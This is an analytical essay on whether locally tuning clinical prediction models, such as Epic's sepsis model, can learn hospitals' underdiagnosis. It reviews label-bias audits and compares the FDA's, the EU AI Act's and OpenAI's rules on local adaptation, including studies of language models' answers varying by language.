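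In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson responded that most of the studies concerned first-generation models, and that the current sepsis model has built-in tuning to handle differences between sites. The company cited Wong and colleagues' study as independent validation. Epic is right that the meta-analysis provides little evidence about version 2. But Wong and colleagues found high variability among hospitals that had all tuned the model. The gap between the best and worst AUROC did shrink, from 0.19 for version 1 to 0.10 for version 2, though any of Epic's four changes could have caused that.

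Some of the remaining variation probably comes from how ill the patients are rather than from a lack of local data. At Mass General Brigham, the same tuned model had an AUROC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Nearly all patients in intensive care are very ill, so those developing sepsis are harder to pick out. Across nine hospitals, version 1 similarly did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A low AUROC at a hospital with very sick patients is therefore weak evidence that the model needs more tuning.

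### Patients whom nobody suspected

Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, and the patient's organ function worsened around the same time. As in the Ohio study of Sepsis Watch, a septic patient is labelled as not having sepsis if no doctor suspected it, and tuning on this definition trains the model on these selective labels. Version 1 learned from the habits of doctors at three other organisations, and version 2 also learns from those of the hospital's own doctors.

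The choice of sepsis definition has a large effect on both the number of cases and the model's measured performance. Mass General Brigham's records contained 5,832 sepsis cases under Sepsis-3 but only 2,366 under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting. The same model had an AUROC of 0.89 for the first definition, 0.94 for the second, and 0.85 for a third that public health agencies use for surveillance.

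Wong and colleagues checked whether version 2 merely follows doctors' orders. They counted only predictions made before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For patients the model correctly flagged, the median warning time before that first order was 1.4 to 7.1 hours. This is good evidence that version 2 depends much less on those orders than version 1 did.

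Dutta and colleagues' results are less clear. Removing predictions made after culture or antibiotic orders did not lower the AUROC for Sepsis-3, but removing those made after the first lactate order cut it from 0.89 to 0.75. That second restriction also improved a measure that reflects the share of alerts that were correct, which suggests that it changed the mix of patients. Neither study can rule out that earlier signs of concern, such as a nurse's assessment, influence the score. Both studies tested whether the model was ahead of doctors who eventually suspected sepsis, so they do not show whether it finds patients whom doctors never suspected.

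The fairness audit has the same weakness. Wong and colleagues compared AUROCs by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that performance followed each group's sepsis rate with no major departures. But those rates depend on whom doctors test and treat. Labels that miss the same patients as the model can hide a gap between groups, as in the chest X-ray dispute. Suppose the hospital treats only half of one group's septic patients, and the tuned model flags 60% of the treated patients and none of the untreated ones. The audit would measure 60% sensitivity in that group, when the true figure is 30%.

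Such rates are hard to interpret. At Michigan, 2.8% of Black patients' encounters in the 2026 study counted as sepsis, compared with 4.5% of White patients'. In Kamran and colleagues' earlier data from the same medical centre, the order was reversed, with 6.2% for Black patients and 4.7% for White patients. The earlier study used other definitions of sepsis and left out emergency visits that did not lead to admission. Either difference could account for the reversal, so the lower rate in 2026 does not prove underdiagnosis, though the audit cannot rule it out.

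### A study that would isolate local tuning

To measure the effect of tuning, researchers would have to run several forms of version 2 on the same patients at the same time, with the same inputs and the same definition of sepsis:

- the untuned model
- the untuned model with only its intercept adjusted to the hospital
- the model tuned on the hospital's own records
- the model tuned on equally many, equally recent records from other hospitals

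The second model would show whether a hospital needs more than a simple recalibration. Tuning also gives the model more and newer data, so if the fourth model did as well as the third, the benefit would come from the extra data and not from anything specific to the hospital.

All four models should run silently, so that none can influence the labels. Wong and colleagues could not run their two versions silently because the hospitals depended on the alerts. Hospitals that have not yet switched on a sepsis alert would suit the study better. The study should include many such hospitals, since tuning may help at some and do harm at others. It should also compare the models at the same number of alerts.

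The most informative patients would be those on whom the tuned and untuned models disagree. Suppose each flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients and they agree on 800. The 200 whom only the untuned model flags are either false alarms that tuning removed or septic patients whom tuning caused the model to miss. If the hospital never ordered cultures for them, all 200 will appear as false alarms in its records. Doctors who don't know which model raised the alert should review these patients, the 200 whom only the tuned model flags, and a random sample of the rest. If 10% of a group of 200 had sepsis, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way. Reviewers can't see the results of tests that nobody ordered, so a prospective study should also give a random sample of patients the same blood tests on arrival, whatever their doctors suspect.

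That would show which model detects sepsis better, but not which helps patients more. To find that out, hospitals would have to assign the tuned and untuned alerts at random and compare deaths, time to antibiotics and unnecessary antibiotic use. MetroHealth ran a similar trial of an earlier Epic model, comparing emergency patients whose doctors could see its alerts with patients who received usual care. The alert group got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital.

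## Audits of what local records leave out or distort

The sepsis studies scored models against diagnoses that exist only when a doctor suspected an infection. To find out what such labels miss, researchers compare them with evidence that depends less on the site's decisions, such as a blood pressure reading, a patient's account of pain or an examination in a population survey.

### Health costs as a stand-in for need

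*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known audit of this kind. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, and many use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. At the hospital in the study, the 3% of patients with the highest scores qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered anyone else above the 55th percentile. The algorithm did not use race. The researchers obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, along with their bills, diagnoses and laboratory results.

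The algorithm predicted the next year's health costs, and by that measure it treated Black and White patients alike. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, with higher blood pressure, poorer control of diabetes and more severe anaemia. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

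The reason was that the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including poor transport, distrust of doctors and discrimination. The cost label correctly recorded what the system had spent, but because that spending was unequal, even an accurate forecast of it underestimated the needs of Black patients.

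In a simulation, the study's researchers replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase measures the size of the gap, but a hospital could not select patients this way, because the simulation uses illnesses that nobody knew about when the algorithm calculated the scores.

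The other result comes from three new models that the researchers trained in the same way to predict different things.

| What the model predicts | Black patients in its top 3% | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
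| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, and each model was still reasonably good at finding the patients who would be selected under the other targets. Doctors' judgement made much less difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

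The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the gap. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients relative to white patients with the same score by 84%.

The count of chronic conditions comes from recorded diagnoses, so if doctors also underdiagnose Black patients, the true gap is larger than the study found. Blood pressure and laboratory values support the result and do not depend on a diagnosis, although laboratory values exist only for patients whom a doctor decided to test.

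### Knee pain that X-ray grades do not explain

Obermeyer and colleagues were able to take a better target from the existing records, but this is harder when the doctors' own measure of disease is in doubt. Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis on a scale developed decades ago in white British populations, according to HealthITAnalytics' *Deep Learning Approach May Reduce Knee Pain Disparities*. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Stress and other causes outside the knee might explain the difference, or the grades might miss damage that causes pain.

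*Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes how researchers tested the second explanation in 2021. They trained a neural network on knee X-rays from 2,877 people, mainly to predict the pain each person reported in a questionnaire. They then tested it on another 1,295 people and measured how much of the racial gap in pain remained between patients with equally severe disease.

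The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the gap in reported pain, and the network's scores accounted for 43%. If Black patients reported 10 points more pain on average, comparing patients with the same grade would leave a gap of 9.1 points, and comparing patients with the same network score would leave 5.7. The result suggests that X-rays contain signs of painful damage that the grades omit. Networks did worse when the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data than when they removed the same number of other patients at random. A hospital with few Black patients might therefore not discover these signs from its own records.

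Reported pain is an imperfect reference too. *Factors associated with predicting knee pain using knee X-ray and personal factors* (Kim, 2024) found that among Koreans with normal knee X-rays, those with depression and those living in rural areas were more likely to have knee pain. UNC School of Medicine cites the stress of racism as another possible contributor. A hospital that undertreats pain will also have patients who report more of it, so reported pain still reflects local care even though it doesn't depend on the radiologist's judgement.

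*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* notes that neural networks can recognise a patient's race from medical scans. A network trained to predict pain might therefore predict more pain for Black patients without detecting any damage, which would also shrink the unexplained gap. Comparing Black patients only with one another avoids this problem, because a network that had only recognised their race could not predict which of them were in more pain.

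### Prescriptions that patients did not take

Hospital records list the drugs that doctors prescribed, and developers usually assume that patients took them. Liang, Suresh and Chen (2025) tested this assumption in *Revealing Treatment Non-Adherence Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Using Large Language Models*, using the records of 3,623 people with high blood pressure at the University of California, San Francisco. They gave GPT-4o, a language model, the prescription from one visit and the doctor's notes from the next, asked it whether the patient had followed the prescription, and then had it check its own answer.

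The model identified 786 patients (21.7%) who had not taken a drug as prescribed. The share was 27% for Black patients and 20% for White patients. Of the 164 notes the researchers could group by reason, 60% mentioned side effects, and 23% described patients who had lost their medication, needed a refill or never collected it.

Physicians reviewed 50 pairs of visits that the model had flagged and 50 that it had not, and disagreed with it on four in each group. Liang and colleagues report this as 92% recall, another name for sensitivity. But most visits are unflagged, so errors there count for more than the balanced sample suggests. In the data for their later experiments, the model flagged 303 of 1,732 pairs. If it was right about 92% of those and missed 8% of the other 1,429, it found about 279 cases and overlooked about 114, for a recall of 71%. (With only four misses to go on, that estimate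 is rough.)

The model also cannot detect what nobody wrote down. Liang and colleagues cite earlier research in which 40 to 50% of people with high blood pressure did not take their drugs as prescribed, about twice the rate in the San Francisco notes. At a hospital where doctors rarely ask, or where patients have no interpreter, the same audit could show excellent adherence.

To measure how non-adherence affects prediction, the researchers trained models to forecast whether a patient's blood pressure would be normal at the next visit. Each training set had 300 pairs of visits, and the share with non-adherence rose from 0 to 90%. They tested every model on 500 pairs in which the patient had apparently taken the drug. AUROC fell by 3% for logistic regression and by 5% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. In the random forest, the gap in false-positive rates between Black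 and other patients doubled from 12.5 to 25 percentage points. A false positive here is a forecast of normal blood pressure for someone whose pressure stays high, so one group received false reassurance much more often.

Removing the 300 non-adherent pairs from the 1,200 training pairs raised the random forest's AUROC slightly, from 0.695 to 0.71, even though it shrank the training set by a quarter.

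Liang and colleagues also report that non-adherence can reverse the estimated effect of a treatment, but their evidence for this is weak. When they compared two common drugs, amlodipine and lisinopril, removing non-adherent patients changed which one appeared to lower systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) more. Every estimate of the difference was below 0.2 mmHg, which is practically zero, and they report no margins of error.

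When a model moves between sites, a difference in how many patients take a drug can look like a difference in how well the drug works. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points in everyone who takes it. If a fifth of patients prescribed it at the source hospital and half of those at the target don't take it, the average reduction after a prescription is 8 points at the source and 5 at the target. A model tuned at the target will correctly predict the smaller reduction. But doctors may then conclude that the drug suits their patients poorly and abandon an effective treatment, even if the real problem is that patients cannot get refills.

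The experiment simulates such a difference between sites by varying the share of non-adherent patients, but all the data come from one health system. It also tests models only on patients who took their drugs, which favours models trained on such patients. This test suits models meant to predict what a drug can do, but a hospital that wants to know how many patients will still have high blood pressure next month also needs to count those who will not take it.

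### Dementia codes that vary from place to place

American hospitals assign each diagnosis a standard code for billing, and many models use these codes as inputs or labels. *Quantifying Diagnostic Signal Decay in Dementia* (Spoto, Tian and colleagues, 2025) examined 3 million hospital stays by 1.8 million people with dementia codes, all covered by Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. More than 75% of the stays had a non-specific code, such as "unspecified dementia". The share of patients with a code for Alzheimer's disease ranged from 42% to 59% across states. Patients often went from a specific code to a vaguer one, although codes should become more specific if specialists are refining the diagnosis.

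Spoto and colleagues measured how different types of code followed one another over time in each of more than 3,000 counties, and compared each county's pattern with the national one. On a scale where 1 means identical, Florida scored 1.00 and Montana 0.77. Rural counties and those with more Black or Hispanic dementia patients tended to score lower. They attribute much of the variation to "diagnostic signal decay", in which codes lose clinical meaning as they pass through different healthcare systems.

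The data support that explanation only indirectly. The national pattern is an average, not a standard of accuracy, so a county whose specialists diagnose with unusual care would also score low. Small counties also tend to differ more from the national pattern by chance, which could account for some of the rural result. When the researchers grouped patients by race across the country, every group's pattern was nearly identical to the national one, scoring 0.98 to 0.99. They acknowledge that separating coding habits from real differences in disease would require reviewing patients' charts.

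Population surveys give a better reference because they assess people whether or not a doctor has diagnosed them. *Undiagnosed dementia and mortality among older adults* (2026) reports that 7.9% of older adults in the United States and 8.0% in Brazil had dementia, after adjustment for age and sex. But 45% of the Americans with dementia had no diagnosis, compared with 76% of the Brazilians. By these figures, about 4.3% of older Americans and 1.9% of older Brazilians have a recorded diagnosis. If an analyst moved a model from American to Brazilian records and adjusted its intercept to match the recorded rate there, everyone's predicted odds of dementia would fall by more than half, although the disease is no rarer in Brazil.

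Even this reference may be inaccurate. The typical Brazilian participant had three years of schooling, compared with 12 for the typical American, and people with little schooling can score low on cognitive tests without being impaired. If that happened here, the survey overestimated dementia in Brazil, and some of the people it counted as undiagnosed do not have dementia.

Recorded diagnoses also vary within countries. *A national survey of dementia diagnosis and care in English memory services* reports diagnosis rates from 61.2% in the South West of England to 70.3% in the North West. The three regions with the highest rates had the most memory-clinic staff relative to their older populations, which suggests that access to clinics affects diagnosis rates. The Midlands fits this explanation poorly because it had the fewest staff relative to its older population but a higher rate than three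 better-staffed regions.

Some regional variation in dementia rates is probably real. Among the older Americans in *The role of educational attainment and quality in U.S. regional variation* (2025), 9% of those in the South had dementia, compared with 7% elsewhere. An analyst who attributed every difference in recorded rates to coding would remove a real difference.

A site's coding can also change over time. *Trends in US Medicare Decedents' Diagnosis of Dementia From 2004 to 2017* (Davis, Chang and colleagues, 2022) found that the share of Medicare patients who were diagnosed with dementia within two years of death rose from 34.7% to 47.2%. The patients' characteristics stayed much the same, and the researchers point to greater awareness and changes in billing. A model retrained during those years could have learned that dementia was becoming more common when doctors were only recording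 it more often.

### A correction that could lower the wrong risks

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Signal Fidelity Index-Aware Calibration for Dementia Predictions Across Heterogeneous Real-World Data*, propose adjusting predictions for the reliability of each patient's codes. Their index averages six scores, which include how specific the codes are, how consistent they are between visits and whether the patient gets a dementia drug. The adjustment needs no outcomes from the target:

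new risk = original risk × (1 + α × (patient's index − source average) ÷ source average)

The constant α sets the strength of the adjustment. With α at 2, which worked best in the main analysis, a patient whose index is 20% below the source average has their estimated risk lowered from 30% to 18%.

Where doctors neglect a disease, this correction can add to the local harm. It lowers the predicted risk for a patient with vague codes and no prescription, who may be a patient the hospital has failed to assess.

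Cheng and colleagues tested the method on 2,500 simulated datasets of 1,000 patients each. It raised sensitivity by 32.5%, but the original model used only age and race. In the simulation, 90% of patients with dementia received a dementia drug, compared with 3% of patients without dementia, so the index revealed who had the disease. Adding that information would improve predictions even if codes were equally reliable everywhere. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* (2025) reports gains for five more conditions, again in simulated data, and calls validation on real patients essential.

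### Re-examining a random sample

A hospital that has no independent outcome to compare with its labels can create one. Suppose the hospital from the opening example, whose records show a disease in 10% of patients, has 10,000 patients. Staff test 300 patients chosen at random from the 9,000 without a diagnosis. If 33 of them (11%) have the disease, the hospital has missed about 990 cases, and the true base rate is about 20%, give or take 3 percentage points.

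The test has to be very specific, because most people without a diagnosis are healthy. If it wrongly finds the disease in 5% of healthy people, a hospital that had missed nobody would still see about 15 positive results in the sample and conclude that it had missed 450 patients. Staff can guard against this by confirming each positive result with a second, independent test.

A sample large enough for the whole hospital may be too small to measure the miss rate in a particular group. If 10% of patients need an interpreter, a sample of 300 will include about 30 of them, and a miss rate of 11% would produce about three missed cases. The hospital should therefore sample such groups separately and in larger numbers. It also has to track who declines the test, since the people it has served worst may be the least willing to come back.

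### Comparing similar patients at different hospitals

Auditors can compare hospitals without ordering new tests. Suppose two hospitals each see 1,000 patients with the same age and symptoms. Hospital A tests 400 and finds 40 cases, while Hospital B tests 200 and finds 24. If the patients really are alike, Hospital B is missing at least 16 cases, even though 12% of its tests find the disease, compared with 10% at Hospital A. Hospital A's 200 additional tests found 16 more cases, a yield of 8%, and doctors can judge whether that justifies the extra testing.

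The comparison's weak point is that it assumes the two hospitals' patients are alike. If Hospital A's patients are sicker in ways the records do not show, the same numbers could arise even if Hospital B missed nobody. The comparison is more convincing when something close to chance, such as which ambulance crew is free, decides which hospital a patient goes to. It also cannot reveal cases that both hospitals miss.

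### How little of this tests local tuning

These audits show that records can be distorted, but they do not show that a model learns the distortion when a hospital tunes it. Spoto and colleagues did not train a model, and Liang and colleagues varied the training data within a single health system.

In Obermeyer and colleagues' study, the commercial algorithm, which its manufacturer had trained on national data, selected a group that was 17.7% Black. The researchers' cost model, trained on the hospital's patients, selected one that was 14.1% Black at the same cut-off. Local training might have lowered the Black share by picking up a spending gap particular to that hospital. But the two models may also have differed in design, the second figure comes from only a third of the patients, and the researchers did not set out to make this comparison. Direct evidence would require scoring the same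 model before and after local tuning against a measure that the hospital's decisions did not produce, and none of these studies did that.

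## Written rules on what may change from site to site

Regulators and developers have written rules on local adaptation before having direct evidence of what local tuning does to a model. These rules can list the changes a developer may make, forbid certain results, or require a process for making and checking changes. American guidance on medical devices, the European Union's AI Act and OpenAI's policy on adapting its models to different countries combine these approaches in different ways.

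To test each rule on a local harm, suppose a hospital diagnoses a disease reliably except in patients who need an interpreter. Of every 1,000 patients, 250 need one. A fifth of each group is ill, or 50 patients who need an interpreter and 150 who don't. Doctors diagnose all 150 but only 5 of the 50. An imported model flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones in both groups. When developers retrain it on the hospital's records, it learns to predict that patients who need an interpreter almost never have the disease, and it stops flagging them.

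| Per 1,000 patients | Imported model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity against the hospital's records | 80% (124 of 155) | 77% (120 of 155) |
| False alarms against the hospital's records | 116 | 60 |
| Sensitivity against the true condition | 80% (160 of 200) | 60% (120 of 200) |
| False alarms against the true condition | 80 | 60 |

Measured against the records, retraining nearly halves the false alarms and lowers sensitivity by 3 percentage points, but sensitivity actually falls by 20 points.

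### Pre-approved updates to American medical devices

A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally has to apply again to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This is impractical for a model that developers retrain every few months, so in 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to authorise planned changes in advance. The manufacturer describes these changes in a predetermined change control plan. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which followed a December 2024 edition. The FDA Group's newsletter reports that the agency removed references to Biden-era AI policy from the 2025 edition. The guidance also covers when a change still requires a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

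Both editions call for a plan with three parts. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. In the 2024 edition, the second part covers how the manufacturer will collect and label new data, retrain the model, measure performance, and install updates and inform users. The manufacturer must also set in advance the results an update needs to pass. If an update fails for reasons connected with the plan, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the update.

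The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. A manufacturer that departs from the plan will probably need a new authorisation, and selling the altered device without one can lead to seizure or an injunction. Changes made under the plan must also stay within the device's intended use. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains a bedside monitor to reduce false alarms. If the new version turns out to predict a patient's deterioration before it starts, the manufacturer cannot advertise that ability without a new application, because the plan did not cover it.

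The FDA lets a plan include changes that differ between hospitals, or even between patients. The manufacturer should explain which local conditions justify such a change, and the labelling should describe site-specific versions. The 2024 edition does not list acceptable conditions. If a manufacturer cites a lower disease rate, the important question is how it will measure that rate.

For judging an update, the FDA's 2024 edition recommends the most suitable available method of establishing each patient's true condition, and test data that generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data. Nothing in the edition makes the hospital's own diagnoses the standard. The FDA also asks manufacturers to consider how they will deal with biases caused by unequal access to treatment in the past, and whether errors in an imperfect reference standard tend to coincide with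 the model's errors. At the interpreter hospital these errors do coincide, since the retrained model misses every patient the doctors missed.

Whether an update passes depends on the test data. In the monitor example, an update passes if it significantly reduces false alarms while sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original. With a margin of 5 points and enough patients, the retrained model passes on the hospital's own records. But it fails on data from hospitals that have similar patients and properly diagnose those who need an interpreter, because its sensitivity on that data is 60%.

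Checking the model's results by subgroup could also expose the problem. Even the hospital's records would show that the model used to flag four of the five diagnosed patients in the interpreter group and now flags none. But someone would have to think of checking that group, and the FDA's usual examples of subgroups are race, ethnicity, disease severity, sex and age.

Testing an update at other hospitals is less helpful when the local change is justified. A model correctly adjusted for a low disease rate will miss more cases at hospitals where the disease is common, so a good local update could fail an outside test. The manufacturer needs accurate labels from the hospital itself to tell a good update from a bad one, and could get them from a random sample of its patients.

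The FDA also recommends that manufacturers compare each new version with both the previous version and the original, which protects against gradual decline. If every update loses 3 points of sensitivity, each can pass a 5-point margin against its predecessor, but the second will fail against the original because it is 6 points below it.

### Local data and feedback under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, and fewer on deployers, such as hospitals that use it. The duties on data and feedback apply to high-risk systems, which include AI in many medical devices.

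Article 10 requires the provider's data to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. A provider therefore can't assume that American records suit a Romanian hospital. Under Article 42, regulators presume that a system meets this duty if its training and test data reflect that setting. Taken alone, this presumption favours the retrained model at the interpreter hospital, because the hospital's records accurately reflect the setting, including its 45 missed diagnoses.

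Other parts of Article 10 make that result less likely. The data must be as complete and free of errors as possible. The provider must look for biases that could endanger health or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps against them. It must also state its assumptions about what the data measure. A provider that wrote down "patients without a diagnosis are healthy" would have identified the assumption that fails at the interpreter hospital. But Article 10 does not prescribe a method for testing that assumption, so the provider could leave it unchecked.

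Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. At the interpreter hospital, this requirement covers any further drop in testing once the retrained model stops flagging these patients, but not the original omission, because the doctors were already missing these patients before the hospital used the model.

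The Act has a provision similar to the American plan. If the provider of a system that keeps learning specifies future changes in the system's first assessment, making those changes does not require a new assessment.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards providers need were late. According to National Law Review, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the Act's text.

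Two of the amendments could affect local adaptation. One lets the European Commission limit particular AI Act duties where a product-safety law already provides equal protection, so medical devices could follow their own sector's rules on some points. The other, Article 4a as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union extended this permission to deployers because their actions can cause bias too. A hospital could use it to check whether its doctors or its model miss more cases in one ethnic group. But hospitals do not have to check, and those with the worst records may have the least interest in doing so.

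### What OpenAI lets a country change

Adapting a language model to a new country raises a related problem. The model has to work in the local language and under local law, but the material used to adapt it may carry local prejudice or official censorship. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) sets out what the company will let its partners change. OpenAI reports that governments want systems they can help build, not just translations. It is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that includes local curricula and teaching methods.

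The limits come from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave.

| May vary between countries | May not vary |
|---|---|
| Language, accent and tone | The ban on severe harms such as violence, terrorism, persecution and mass surveillance |
| Curricula and teaching methods | The ban on targeted or large-scale exclusion, manipulation and undermining civic participation |
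| Reflection of local norms and values, within the fixed limits | The commitment to protect users' privacy |
| Content that the law requires OpenAI to leave out, if each affected answer discloses the omission | In ChatGPT and similar products, the substance and balance of facts, and access to safety-critical information |

OpenAI calls the first three limits red-line principles, and they apply wherever anyone uses its models. The rule on facts comes from the Model Spec's clause on keeping an objective point of view. OpenAI commits to that rule, and to disclosing omissions, for products it offers directly to consumers. A ministry that builds its own service on an OpenAI model would still be subject to the red lines, but the disclosure commitment would not cover the service's users.

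When a law forces OpenAI to omit something, the answer must state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. It must also identify anything added. For example, a student who asked about a disputed election would know that the government had restricted the answer.

Suppose medical students near the interpreter hospital use a localised ChatGPT, and their textbook describes the disease as rare among people who do not speak the national language. OpenAI's policy allows the model to teach the local curriculum, but not to leave out evidence that doctors overlook the disease in this group. This requirement helps if someone has published such evidence. If the hospital's records are the only source, a model that reports the known facts fairly will repeat the hospital's mistake. The ban on exclusion probably does not help either, because nobody is using the model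 to exclude these patients.

### Answers that change with the language

OpenAI allows a model's language to vary but not the substance of its answers, which may be hard to achieve. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when a government restricts a right. For each of 24 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they had GPT-4.1 write six scenarios, each combining a mild or severe restriction with normal conditions, civil unrest or a natural disaster. They then used Google Translate to translate the 144 English scenarios into seven other languages, for a total of 1,152.

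Eleven models responded in free text, and GPT-4.1 rated each answer from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). Most models endorsed restrictions more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the largest gap, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi for the same scenarios. All the models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on political and civil ones. They also accepted severe restrictions more readily after a natural disaster than during civil unrest.

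Some of the language differences could come from the machine translations, although translating the scenarios back into English gave similar meanings. Samway and colleagues urge particular caution about Zulu. Some models also gave quite different ratings when asked for a number instead of a paragraph. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently. Still, the results give developers a good reason to compare a model's answers across languages before promising that only the wording will change.

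A short instruction telling each model to act as a staunch defender of either individual rights or government authority had an even larger effect. In English, the average ratings under the two instructions differed by 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B averaged 2.27 with no instruction and almost 5 when told to defend government authority, while Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 under the same instruction. A local partner who can write a model's instructions may be able to change its position on rights without retraining it.

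### Teaching a model local norms

Other researchers want models to follow local norms more closely. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to identify the social norms that apply to a situation and pass them to a second model, which writes the answer. When asked about sunscreen, for example, the second model may add advice on suitable clothing. The training data came from 610 norm statements covering 124 countries and regions. On a test called SafeWorld, 76.8% of answers reflected at least one of the expected norms, compared with 52.4% when the second model worked alone.

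The method's advantage over simpler ones is less certain. In a smaller sample that people scored, an untrained norm-writing model given three worked examples did slightly better, with 75% to the method's 73%.

Scoring answers this way has the same weakness as scoring a clinical model against local diagnoses. An answer gets credit for matching the reference norm, whether or not the norm is good. If the reference norm were that a wife should obey her husband, an answer advising her to obey would count as a success.

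Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, raise another objection to such benchmarks. Developers use nationality, religion or survey answers as stand-ins for culture, often without justifying the choice. A model that gets 90% of a culture quiz right may still misunderstand what people mean. Orlowski and colleagues want developers to define the particular setting they are adapting to and evaluate models by observing how people there use them. Observation would probably give developers a better account of local norms, but they would still have to decide which ones a model should follow.

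### The dispute over fixed limits

OpenAI defends fixed limits by arguing that human safety and human rights come first everywhere. EU legislators similarly ban certain uses of AI throughout the Union, and Samway and colleagues suggest the Universal Declaration as a possible basis for evaluating models. The argument for fixed limits is strongest where a local practice harms people who have little say in local rules or records. The patients who need an interpreter can't correct the hospital's data, and a persecuted minority is unlikely to be consulted about a national chatbot. Samway and colleagues' experiment adds a practical reason for fixed limits, since a model without them may adopt whatever position its operator prefers.

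One objection to written limits is that whoever writes them treats their own culture's standards as universal. Samway and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that developers have often aligned models from a Western perspective. They acknowledge that cultures interpret some rights differently, and propose further tests based on African and Southeast Asian human rights declarations. They repeated part of their study with the European Convention on Human Rights and found similar patterns, but this doesn't answer the objection because the Convention is itself a Western document.

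*Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) offers evidence that a model's default way of responding has norms of its own. Van Nuenen compared advice from four inexpensive models with popular human replies to 11,565 posts on a Reddit forum about relationships. The models often identified the same warning signs as the commenters but recommended action less often. In cases of abuse or danger where most commenters advised leaving, the models did so about half as often. Van Nuenen suggests safety training and the averaging of many sources in the training data as possible causes.

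Part of that gap comes from the study's design, because he chose those cases for how strongly commenters agreed on leaving. He also does not treat the forum as correct. Its members tend to assume that a person can afford to leave and has somewhere to go, which may not be true elsewhere. He concludes that the models' cautious style is an alternative set of norms, "not a neutral one".

This evidence supports the objection more strongly for tone and personal advice than for the red lines. A model can follow a rule against helping a government persecute people without sounding like an American therapist. OpenAI's policy lets tone vary, so in principle it can accommodate much of van Nuenen's criticism. The harder cases involve rights that societies balance differently, such as free expression and protection from insult. In those cases, a fixed limit imposes one answer to a question that people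 still dispute.

Underdiagnosis usually results from a lack of knowledge rather than from local values. The interpreter hospital's doctors leave these patients untreated because they don't know the patients are ill, not because they think they should. Respect for local values is therefore no reason to keep missing these diagnoses, and a universal statement of rights does not reveal that they are being missed.

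### Why the wording of a rule matters

The three rules differ in how much they rely on each approach:

| | Lists permitted changes | Forbids results | Requires a process |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | Yes, separately for each device | Updates that fail the plan's tests | Yes, in detail |
| EU AI Act | Only where the provider specifies changes in advance | A set of banned practices | Yes, for data, bias and feedback |
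| OpenAI's localisation policy | Yes, in broad terms | Red-line uses and, in its own products, a changed balance of facts | Mainly disclosure to users |

A list of permitted changes cannot protect the interpreter hospital's patients if it describes only the changes and not the reasons for them. A rule such as "The manufacturer may adjust the model to the local disease rate" permits the same adjustment whether few cases are recorded because the disease is rare or because doctors are missing it. The causal criteria discussed earlier require a reason for the change, and the manufacturer could give one when the FDA asks for the local conditions behind it.

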